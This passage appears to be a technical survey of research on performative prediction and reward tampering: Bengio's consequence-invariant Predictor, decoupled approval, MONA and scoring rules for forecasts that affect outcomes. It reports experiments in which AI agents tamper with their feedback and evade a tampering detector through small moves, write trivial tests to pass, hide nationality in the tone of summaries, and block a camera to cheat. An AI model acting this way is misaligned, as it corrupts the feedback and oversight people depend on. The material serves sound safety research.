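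Sometimes no forecast is consistent, as with the traffic warning that everyone obeys. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest gap between the two sides of the equation. In the traffic example, that forecast is 0.5, which is just high enough to prevent the event. Telling people what will happen with and without a warning would be more useful.

Before releasing anything, the scaffold also applies a guardrail. For a harmful event H that the designers have specified, it calculates

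Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)))

where c is the context and logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold withholds the forecast. Suppose that H is a bank run and that its probability is 30% if no forecast appears. Releasing 0.1 gives a Δ of zero, while releasing 0.9 gives about 3.0.

The complete system is therefore not consequence-blind, since it releases 0.1 in order to lower the chance of a run from 30% to 10%. The design confines such choices to code that people can inspect, but the guardrail still depends on the Predictor's estimates of harm.

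### The formal requirement

The ban on consequence-based signals describes the training code. Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using rearrangements of possible futures. Let σ be a rearrangement that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In other words, it treats futures alike if the prior gives no reason to distinguish them. The requirement applies to training, since an imperfect Predictor will break this equality through ordinary errors. The objective and the updates must satisfy

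J(Q) = J(σQ) and ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

where σQ is the Predictor with its answers rearranged in the same way, and ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}) is the probability that an update turns one Predictor into the other.

In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the probability that it moves right equals the released forecast, provided the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy does not determine which to give. To steer the marker to +5, a Predictor could forecast 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of +5, including at −3 and +3. But swapping left and right is one of the permitted rearrangements, so an invariant Predictor's forecasts at −3 and +3 must add up to 1. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +5 from both positions.

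It could still steer the marker to zero, because swapping left and right does not move zero. Protection depends on how many suitable symmetries a situation has, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this for realistic cases. They prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant, and argue that rewarding preferred outcomes would break the invariance of the objective. They have not worked out exactly how the mathematical requirement relates to the ban on signals, and acknowledge that the requirement would be difficult to test from a model's behaviour.

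### The safety bound

Byrnes and Hubinger disagreed about whether a model might learn to plan even though training never rewards it. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of such an accident. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing. Their theorem is

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

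The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when all randomly initialised networks are grouped into narrow bands by their loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous networks within a band. If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is no more than one in a million.

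The proof is short because the bound follows mostly from the definitions of the two quantities. Whether the bound is reassuring depends on premises the paper does not prove.

| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if C_bad is finite and training reaches no networks that were impossible at the start | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the coordination that serious harm requires |
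| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of a signal that rewards harm |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation | Assumed |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough | Assumed, to be checked for each use |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error has a probability of 1% and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

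It matters a great deal whether the errors are independent, because a neural network uses the same weights for every user, and one mistaken belief about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of networks had that belief, about 1% of networks would be dangerous. A related problem, mentioned in the appendix, is that dangerous errors could be common if they lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

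In practice, researchers cannot calculate either quantity directly. They could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous networks with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would provide little information about the low-loss bands that matter most.

The bound also measures danger using the posterior's estimates. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the guardrail may miss it even when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or several Predictors that influence one another.

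### Between training runs

The theorem covers one training run on one dataset. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add a deployed model's effects on the world to the next dataset as ordinary records, so the second version can train on events that the first version caused.

Good records could limit the resulting drift. Suppose the newspaper in the bank example has published only forecasts of 0.9. If the dataset records those forecasts as well as the outcomes, the next Predictor can learn that runs follow them 90% of the time, without applying that rate to forecasts of 0.1. But it would have no direct evidence about forecasts of 0.1. Influence that leaves no record, such as a habit people pick up from a chatbot, would still look like independent human behaviour.

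Selection between runs is harder to control. Bengio and colleagues say in their introduction that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors. But their formal requirements apply within a run and allow developers to select models by how well they fit that run's dataset. Once the dataset contains the effects of earlier releases, developers could follow those requirements and still favour a design that made the world easier to predict.

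For example, suppose a company tries two scaffold designs in similar regions. One releases a forecast of 0.6 for bank runs and the other releases 0.9. Both forecasts are consistent, but their average losses are 0.67 and 0.33. If the company keeps the design with the lower loss, it keeps the one that caused more runs. This selection is an outer loop like those in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The company could avoid this by comparing the designs only on records from before it deployed either, but it would learn nothing about how well they handle recent events.

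More frequent training would narrow the gap between runs. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers would currently have to retrain or fine-tune the Predictor to add new observations, and that it could benefit from research on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use. If developers updated the same weights every night on the previous day's events, each night could count as a separate run on a fixed dataset, but over a month the process would be much like ordinary online training. Bengio and colleagues say their analysis does not cover training the Predictor on its own interactions and their downstream results. Their argument that dangerous networks are rare also assumes that training starts from random weights.

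### Costs and plans for testing

Starting from random weights is expensive because developers cannot build on an existing language model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model with the new objective would lose the mathematical guarantees but might still work well enough. Training a separate Predictor to monitor another AI of similar ability would roughly double the training cost. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of the interview, reports critics' concern that leading AI systems are improving so quickly that the design will arrive too late to matter.

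LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger model and track whether it becomes less deceptive. In early work, LawZero has had trouble measuring how much ability models lose. Most of the open-weight models it tried scored worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because they had overfitted those tests.

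Later in 2026, Lu and Bengio still describe the Predictor by its design requirements and report no tests of a trained version. The planned experiments would measure honesty and ability within a single version. To find out whether steering develops between runs, researchers would have to train several versions in succession, each on data the previous one influenced.

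## Decoupled approval: judging outputs apart from their effects

Training on a fixed dataset prevents a predictor from learning from its own use until the next training run. Developers often want models to learn sooner, especially from people's ratings of their answers. But an answer can influence the rating it receives, and training may then reward that influence. Decoupled approval is meant to prevent this by having people rate a different output from the one that was put into effect.

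### How an output can corrupt its own rating

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that trains on its user's satisfaction scores. The assistant can earn higher scores by being more useful or by making the user easier to please. The second is a form of tampering, which means changing the feedback instead of doing the task better. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both, because the user gives the score after the assistant has acted.

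Let A(a) be a judge's approval of output a, including its expected long-term consequences, and let c(a) be the amount by which carrying out a changes the rating. If π(a) is the probability that the model chooses a, the average update is

E[(A(a) + c(a)) ∇log π(a)] = ∇E[A(a)] + ∇E[c(a)]

The last term trains the model to corrupt its own ratings. It is an example of the steering term that reinforcement learning adds to the gradient.

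### One output to carry out, another to judge

Uesato and colleagues remove this term by sampling twice from the same model:

```
done   = sample(model)
judged = sample(model)         # independent of done
carry_out(done)
rating = approval of judged    # may be corrupted by done
update = rating * gradient(log_prob(judged))
```

If a is the output carried out and a′ the one judged, the average update is now

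E[(A(a′) + c(a)) ∇log π(a′)] = E[A(a′) ∇log π(a′)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇log π(a′)]

The last term splits into a product because a and a′ are independent. Its second factor is zero, since the probabilities always add up to 1:

E[∇log π(a′)] = Σ π(a′) · ∇π(a′)/π(a′) = ∇Σ π(a′) = ∇1 = 0

Only the approval term remains. Corruption still affects individual ratings, but on average it raises the ratings of good and bad outputs equally.

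For example, suppose a model chooses equally often between an honest answer, which deserves a rating of 1, and a tampering answer, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If a single weight controls how often the model tampers, the gradient of the log probability with respect to that weight is +0.5 for the tampering answer and −0.5 for the honest one.

| Carried out | Judged | Rating | Push towards tampering |
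|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5.0 |

Ordinary training includes only the first and last rows, which average +2.25, so the model learns to tamper. Decoupled training includes all four rows equally often, and they average −0.25, so tampering becomes less common. Individual updates vary by much more than 0.25, however, so the trend could take a few hundred ratings to show.

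The judge can disapprove of tampering without recognising it as tampering. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagines an assistant that could overwrite the file containing its satisfaction scores. To disapprove, the judge only has to see that rewriting the file doesn't help the user.

### When the corruption depends on what is judged

The proof requires the corruption to be the same for every output that might be judged. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings only of similar outputs. For instance, a persuasive argument for a policy may make people rate other arguments for that policy more highly.

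If the corruption depends on both answers, as c(a, a′), it no longer separates from the gradient. Suppose tampering in the example above adds 10 only when the judged answer is also the tampering one. The third row's rating then falls from 11 to 1 and its push becomes −0.5, so the average over all four rows is +1.0 and the model learns to tamper.

The result depends on how common tampering is at the start. If the model tampers with probability q, the average push is

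q(1 − q)(10q − 1)

This is negative when q is below 0.1, so a model that tampers less than 10% of the time will learn to tamper less, while one that tampers more often than that will learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method would still work if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough, but leave the proof to future work.

Independent sampling at each step can also fail if the algorithm maintains running estimates. Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled Q-learning on a small problem with one desired action and one corrupting action. When the agent prefers the corrupting action, it usually both takes that action and is judged on it, so high ratings coincide with judgments of that action. A similar correlation misled Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents. Larger updates for actions the agent seldom submits for judgment correct this. With this correction,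 98% of runs favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps, compared with 15% without the correction and none without decoupling.

### Agents that can move their own scoreboard

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change the feedback by pushing them. Moving one block corrupts the next piece of feedback, while moving the other corrupts all later feedback in that episode.

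The main task was to gather small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. A network trained on uncorrupted rewards provided the judgments and did not penalise tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
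| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent whose rewards nobody could corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. The decoupled policy gradient agent matched that figure. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from training on approval of each action without counting later rewards. Without decoupling, agents trained this way did not seek out the blocks, but still tampered with them when they came across them while gathering apples.

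The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move the blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling made a larger difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with strong corruption. The decoupled policy gradient agent reached at least 80% of the judge's own performance in all of them, compared with 35% of them for the version without decoupling. In a second 3D task, where the judge did penalise tampering, agents trained on approval tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore seems most useful when judges don't notice tampering.

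### MONA and the later rewards it ignores

Decoupling separates a rating from the effects of the current action, but an agent can also prepare over several steps to earn a reward it doesn't deserve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this problem, which they call multi-step reward hacking. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

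r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the action with the rewards that actually followed. Under MONA, an action that secretly prepares a later hack earns nothing for it unless the overseer thinks the action looks useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged.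 The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests, although both methods used the same ratings.

In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The data was designed so that nationality always gave the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The ordinary model scored higher by conveying nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. MONA's model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on the applications did not affect its score.

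In the third task, set in a grid, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the published results. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and training stopped the cheating, so MONA can remove the behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

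The approval in those grid experiments came from a perfect model of the intended behaviour. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

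### How outcomes can return through approval

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using the action's real results. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke this rule in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting it decide on the loan, and using the score of that decision as approval. The hack returned, as the model learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

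Consulting a better forecaster can have a similar effect. If the overseer bases approval on a prediction market, traders may notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score and bid up the price without mentioning that the score is undeserved. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for overseers to approve only steps that would help the overseers finish the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent most. In their main experiments, the overseer instead estimated how useful a step would be if the agent continued.

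An overseer can also misjudge what an output will lead to. In an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's designers, discussed an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the finished book and likes it without realising that it would be propaganda. Approval then rewards the first step of a long plan, even though no later reward reaches that step.

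Lindner also acknowledged that MONA's success in the programming task probably depended partly on how the rater happened to score tests. If the rater had scored only correctness, trivial tests would have earned as much as thorough ones, and MONA would not have trained the model to prefer either. The rater seems to have favoured thorough tests slightly, although it was not instructed to.

### Applying both methods to a predictor

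Developers could adapt decoupling to forecasting by sampling two forecasts for each question, publishing one and scoring the other against the outcome. In the earlier example, where a published forecast of p gives an event a probability of 0.1 + 0.8p, ordinary reinforcement learning favoured 0.9 over the honest 0.5. With decoupling, if the model still chooses equally often between 0.9 and 0.5, the event happens 66% of the time on average, whichever forecast developers score.

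| Forecast | Average score when published and scored | Average score when only scored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.85 |

Decoupling reverses the preference because the scored forecast is no longer rewarded for influencing the event. Unlike erasure, it doesn't withhold any answers from users. The outcome still depends on what the model tends to publish, so this method has the same fixed points as a stop-gradient, including the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.9 in the bank example.

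This adaptation uses outcomes, whereas Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to use a judge's opinion. If the judge believes an event has probability g and rates forecasts by their expected squared error, the highest-rated forecast is g, even if the judge is wrong. The predictor then learns to repeat the judge's beliefs. This is a serious drawback for questions whose answers soon become known, but approval may be the only feedback available for a forecast about the next century.

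Developers also have to decide what the judge should approve. A judge asked which bank forecast will prove accurate could approve both 0.1 and 0.9, while one asked which is better to publish would probably choose 0.1. Training on answers to the second question teaches the predictor to steer toward outcomes the judge likes, so the predictor is no longer consequence-blind.

MONA removes only a predictor's incentive to influence later rewards. In Krueger and colleagues' supervised test, a learner loses 0.25 now to make the next round easier, and under MONA only that loss would count. But when a forecast of a bank run changes the chance of that same run, the effect is part of the forecast's own score. If developers used that score as the immediate reward, training with MONA would still reward the predictor for influencing the run. They would need decoupling, or approval that ignores the outcome,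 to remove this incentive. An outer loop that selects models by their total scores could also bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

### What judges miss

Neither method corrects for a judge who approves of the wrong answer. A model can flatter the judge in a single step, and the judge may rate a flattering answer highly even if the model never sends it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* found that models can learn to target a small minority of users whose feedback is easy to game. It also notes that users may rate an answer highly before its harm becomes apparent.

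Training on comparisons between a model's own answers can also reinforce traits that people didn't mean to reward. *How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Is Exploited to Optimize Misaligned Biases* (2026) points out that such comparisons record which answer people preferred but not why. For instance, if a model's clearest answers also tend to favour one political party, people may choose them for their clarity, and training will reinforce the political slant as well.

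Decoupling can make judging harder, because people must assess outputs whose effects they never see. It may also require many judgments. The apple-gathering agents took roughly 100 million steps with a simulated judge, although Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. MONA can also miss good plans, because an overseer won't approve of a plan that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before it proved brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

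Lasting corruption is harder to remove. Shah noted that the 3D world reset after every episode, which undid any tampering, whereas a real assistant that overwrote its score file might never receive an accurate score again. Decoupling would stop training from reinforcing the tampering, but it wouldn't undo the damage. It could still work despite a permanent change that raised every rating equally, but not one that replaced them all with the same number, because the ratings would then contain no information.

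Sampling a separate output also can't undo the influence that earlier outputs may already have had on judges' beliefs. Suppose that months of conversation have led people to rate the tampering answer in the example above two points higher than it deserves. It now receives 2 and the honest answer 1, so decoupled training favours tampering, however rare it is.

Developers could recruit judges who have never used the model, or train an automated judge on ratings collected before the model's release. The model can't change a frozen judge, but it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened when a frozen copy of a model scored that model's confidence.

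## Scoring rules for a single predictor that can affect the outcome

Stop-gradients, erasure and decoupling all prevent training from rewarding a forecast for its own effect on the outcome. A simpler alternative would be a score under which the honest forecast does best even when training counts that effect, but for a single predictor, such a score exists only in special cases.

### Why honesty stops paying

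Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the condition that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic score, which gives a loss of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the event's unpredictability, which is largest at q = 0.5. A predictor whose forecast people see can lower its loss by reducing either term. With erasure, the forecast can't change the second term.

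Suppose that a published forecast of p gives the event a probability of

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7)

Raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by two, so the influence (the slope of f) is 0.2. The only fixed point is 0.70.

| Forecast | True probability afterwards | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
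| 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.0016 | 0.2059 | 0.2075 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
| 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | 0.2080 |
| 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.0256 | 0.1924 | 0.2180 |

The best-scoring report is about 0.767, which is five percentage points higher than the event's probability once the report is made. Exaggerating lowers the score by 0.0028 through inaccuracy but raises it by 0.0055 by making the event more predictable.

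The same thing happens under other proper scores. Let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast of p. Oesterheld and colleagues use a standard result that every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event has an expected value of G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), where G is strictly convex. If q = f(p), the slope of the expected score is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p)

At an accurate forecast, f(p) − p is zero and only f′(p)G′(p) remains. G′(p) is the predictor's stake in the event, the difference between its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. An accurate forecast of 0.70, for example, has a quadratic loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the stake is 0.40. Unless the stake or the influence, f′(p), is zero, some small misreport will score better than the accurate forecast.

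Under the quadratic and logarithmic scores, a predictor that forecasts above 0.5 scores better if the event happens, one that forecasts below 0.5 scores better if it doesn't, and one that forecasts 0.5 scores the same either way. These scores therefore push forecasts toward 0 or 1 when a higher forecast makes the event more likely, as it does here. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) compares the predictor to a trader who buys contracts that pay $1 if a candidate wins. At first the trader buys only at prices that seem fair. Once the trader owns many contracts, though, they gain from the candidate's victory, and may buy a few more at a loss if the purchase makes that victory more likely.

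### How far the best report is from the truth

An accurate forecast could still score best if the stake or the influence happened to be zero at a fixed point. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if people's reactions are drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

They also limit the size of the error. For a yes-or-no event, their bound amounts to

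|p − f(p)| ≤ influence × |stake| / curvature

where the curvature, G″(p), measures how quickly the score punishes small errors. For the quadratic score, the right-hand side is the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053, exactly the error of the best report.

The logarithmic score, whose negative is the loss used to train language models, does somewhat better. Its error is at most about 0.22 times the influence. The best report in the example is 0.752, which makes the true probability 0.710.

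The outcome can be far from the fixed point even when the error is small. The bound on this distance is the bound on the error divided by one minus the influence, so it becomes useless as the influence approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with an event whose only accurate forecast is 80%. Below 80%, the true probability falls by 0.97 points for each point the forecast falls, so a forecast of zero gives the event a probability of 2.4%. That forecast is nearly accurate and has an expected quadratic loss of 0.024, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast of 80%. The best-scoring forecast therefore almost prevents an event that would be likely under the honest forecast.

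### Exponential scores for yes-or-no events

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to choose a score whose curvature is large compared with its stake. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential scores, which are equivalent to

S(p, y) = e^(Kp) (1/K + y − p)

The stake is e^(Kp) and the curvature is Ke^(Kp), so the error is at most the influence divided by K. A developer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the error as small as they want by raising K. The table applies this to the example with an influence of 0.2.

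| K | Best report | True probability afterwards | Cost of a small misreport at 75%, relative to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8250 | 0.7250 | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 0.7250 | 0.7050 | 148 times |
| 20 | 0.7125 | 0.7025 | 22,000 times |
| 100 | 0.7025 | 0.7005 | 5 × 10²¹ times |

This accuracy comes with uneven incentives, as the last column shows. With K = 20, a misreport matters 22,000 times as much when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Training on this score would do little to teach a model to predict unlikely events well. Oesterheld and colleagues point out a similar problem with paying human experts this way, since they would earn millions of dollars for accuracy in one range of probabilities and a few cents in another.

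They also prove that no proper score can avoid this. For any given influence, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalty for a misreport must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The minimum growth rate they prove is much slower than the rate for the exponential scores, so somewhat milder scores may exist, but high accuracy would still require extreme differences in penalty.

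### Three or more outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, for any given influence there is some error that no proper score can rule out, even with extreme weighting.

The reason is roughly geometric. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and contour lines on it connect accurate forecasts with equal expected scores. Suppose the predictor misreports by moving its forecast along a contour, and people react in a way that shifts the outcome probabilities toward a higher score. The predictor's gain is proportional to the slope of the score times the strength of this influence, while its loss from misreporting is proportional to the slope times how sharply the contour bends. A steeper score raises both by the same factor, so only a sharper bend would deter the misreport, and contours that fit around a circle inside the triangle can't bend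 sharply everywhere. A yes-or-no forecast has no contour to move along, which is why exponential scores work there.

The unavoidable error may be small. For weak influence, the proof establishes an error of only about 0.013 times the influence, while the general bound for the quadratic score with three outcomes is 0.82 times the influence. A score better than the quadratic could therefore exist, but the proof doesn't provide one.

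Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes to see how large errors might be in practice. In each run, they randomly chose the outcome probabilities that would result from forecasting each outcome with certainty. A forecast that spread probability across several outcomes produced the corresponding weighted average of those probabilities. They then searched for the forecast with the best quadratic score. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished within the two-minute limit.

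The mean distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, the same error as giving one outcome seven percentage points too much and another seven too little. Its mean distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Errors were larger when the influence was stronger, but they depended even more on how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal probability.

These averages describe a predictor that strongly affects the outcome. The line the researchers fitted to their results implies a mean influence of about 0.56. Few published forecasts move events that much, but Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model's influence could compound over many predictions.

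### Penalties for misreporting

Another option is to keep an ordinary score and punish dishonesty separately. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. Let p₀ be the event's probability before anyone publishes a forecast, and α the influence. If the expected penalty is (k/2)(p − p₀)², the best report under the quadratic score is

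p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α)

provided that k is greater than 4α − 2 and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p₀ = 0.7 and α = 0.2, the best report falls from 0.767 without a penalty to 0.736 when k is 1, 0.707 when k is 10 and 0.701 when k is 100.

The optimal report never reaches 0.7, because a small enough misreport always raises the expected score by more than the penalty lowers it. Chan proves that no penalty of this kind makes honesty optimal under any symmetric, strictly proper score, unless p₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1.

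Chan also considers a case where people react against the forecast, such as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. In Chan's model, a forecast of 90% would lower a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 64%. The reports that score best are too close to 50%, because a confident forecast would make the election less predictable. It also becomes unclear which report is honest, since Chan treats 90% as the honest report even though publishing it makes it wrong.

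Giving the same score whatever the outcome makes honesty optimal in Chan's model, because only the audit penalty then depends on the report. For a human expert, this would be a fixed salary with a fine for misreporting. But the audit measures the distance from p₀, so the auditor must already roughly know the right answer. A developer with that knowledge could train the predictor on p₀ directly. Chan acknowledges that the audit assumes this knowledge, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

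### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Even a score that guaranteed accurate reports could leave the predictor a choice between several of them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* describes a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the system gave them. The table uses the paper's formula for how the startup's chances respond to the forecast.

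| Forecast of success | Chance of success afterwards | Expected quadratic loss | Expected score with a bonus of 1 for success | Expected score with a bonus of 1 for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Among the three accurate forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 get the same quadratic score, which is higher than the score for 0.8. Reports of 0 and 1 score highest overall because, although slightly wrong, they make the startup's fate more predictable.

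The last two columns show how easily a proper score can give the predictor a preferred outcome. Adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome leaves a proper score proper, because the bonus doesn't affect honesty when the predictor has no influence. Once the predictor has influence, the bonus rewards it for making the startup succeed or fail. Treutlein and colleagues use two scores equivalent to these to show that a proper score can favour either outcome. The exponential scores also favour one outcome, since they always give the predictor an incentive to make the event happen.

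No strictly proper score based on a single outcome can give all accurate forecasts the same expected score. Because G is strictly convex, at least one of any two accurate forecasts must score better than every accurate forecast between them. If the score is symmetric between the two outcomes, the accurate forecast farther from 50% always scores better. The bank-run forecasts of 10% and 90% tie only because they are equally far from 50%.

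Treutlein and colleagues worry that this preference could be dangerous in a predictor with great influence, because they argue that the most predictable worlds are more likely to be ones in which people are dead or under the control of a misaligned AI. The proofs show only that a score would reward a predictor for moving events in a predictable direction, not that it could bring about such a world. The startup example shows that the choice can matter a great deal even when little is at stake for anyone else.

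Honesty alone doesn't determine which forecast to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that developers can always find well-calibrated predictions efficiently, even when people react abruptly. The method chooses at random among forecasting rules learned during training, so it works even where no single forecast is accurate. For the traffic warning that everyone obeys, it could alternate between 49% and 51%. Jams would then occur half the time, matching the average forecast, but each individual forecast would be badly wrong. The paper also shows that a perfectly calibrated predictor can have the worst possible loss when every predictor is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would cause.

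*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes removing the predictor's choice by having it report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed rule. The rule selects the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted some part of the set and acted on that part. For the startup, whose chance of success is 40% without a forecast, the set runs from 10% to about 26% and includes a few isolated values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because repeated forecasts starting from 40% would settle at 10%. A variant that must include every accurate forecast reports everything from 10% to 90%.

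Neither answer would help the founder much, and the designers still have to choose between the two rules. Proper scores also work poorly for sets, so the paper proposes training a network to give ordinary probabilities for each hypothetical report and using a separate search for the selection. But only the report that people see produces an outcome, and how to train the network on the others is an open question.

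### Scoring more than one outcome

The preference for predictable events comes from the q(1 − q) in the expected loss. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to remove it by observing several outcomes after the same forecast. With two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, their corrected quadratic loss simplifies to

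(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

Its expected value is (p − f(p))², which is zero at every fixed point and positive elsewhere. In the opening example, the honest forecast of 0.70 now scores better than 0.767. In the startup example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all have an expected loss of zero, so the score does not favor any of them. A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' post had suggested that scoring forecasts in batches might achieve this.

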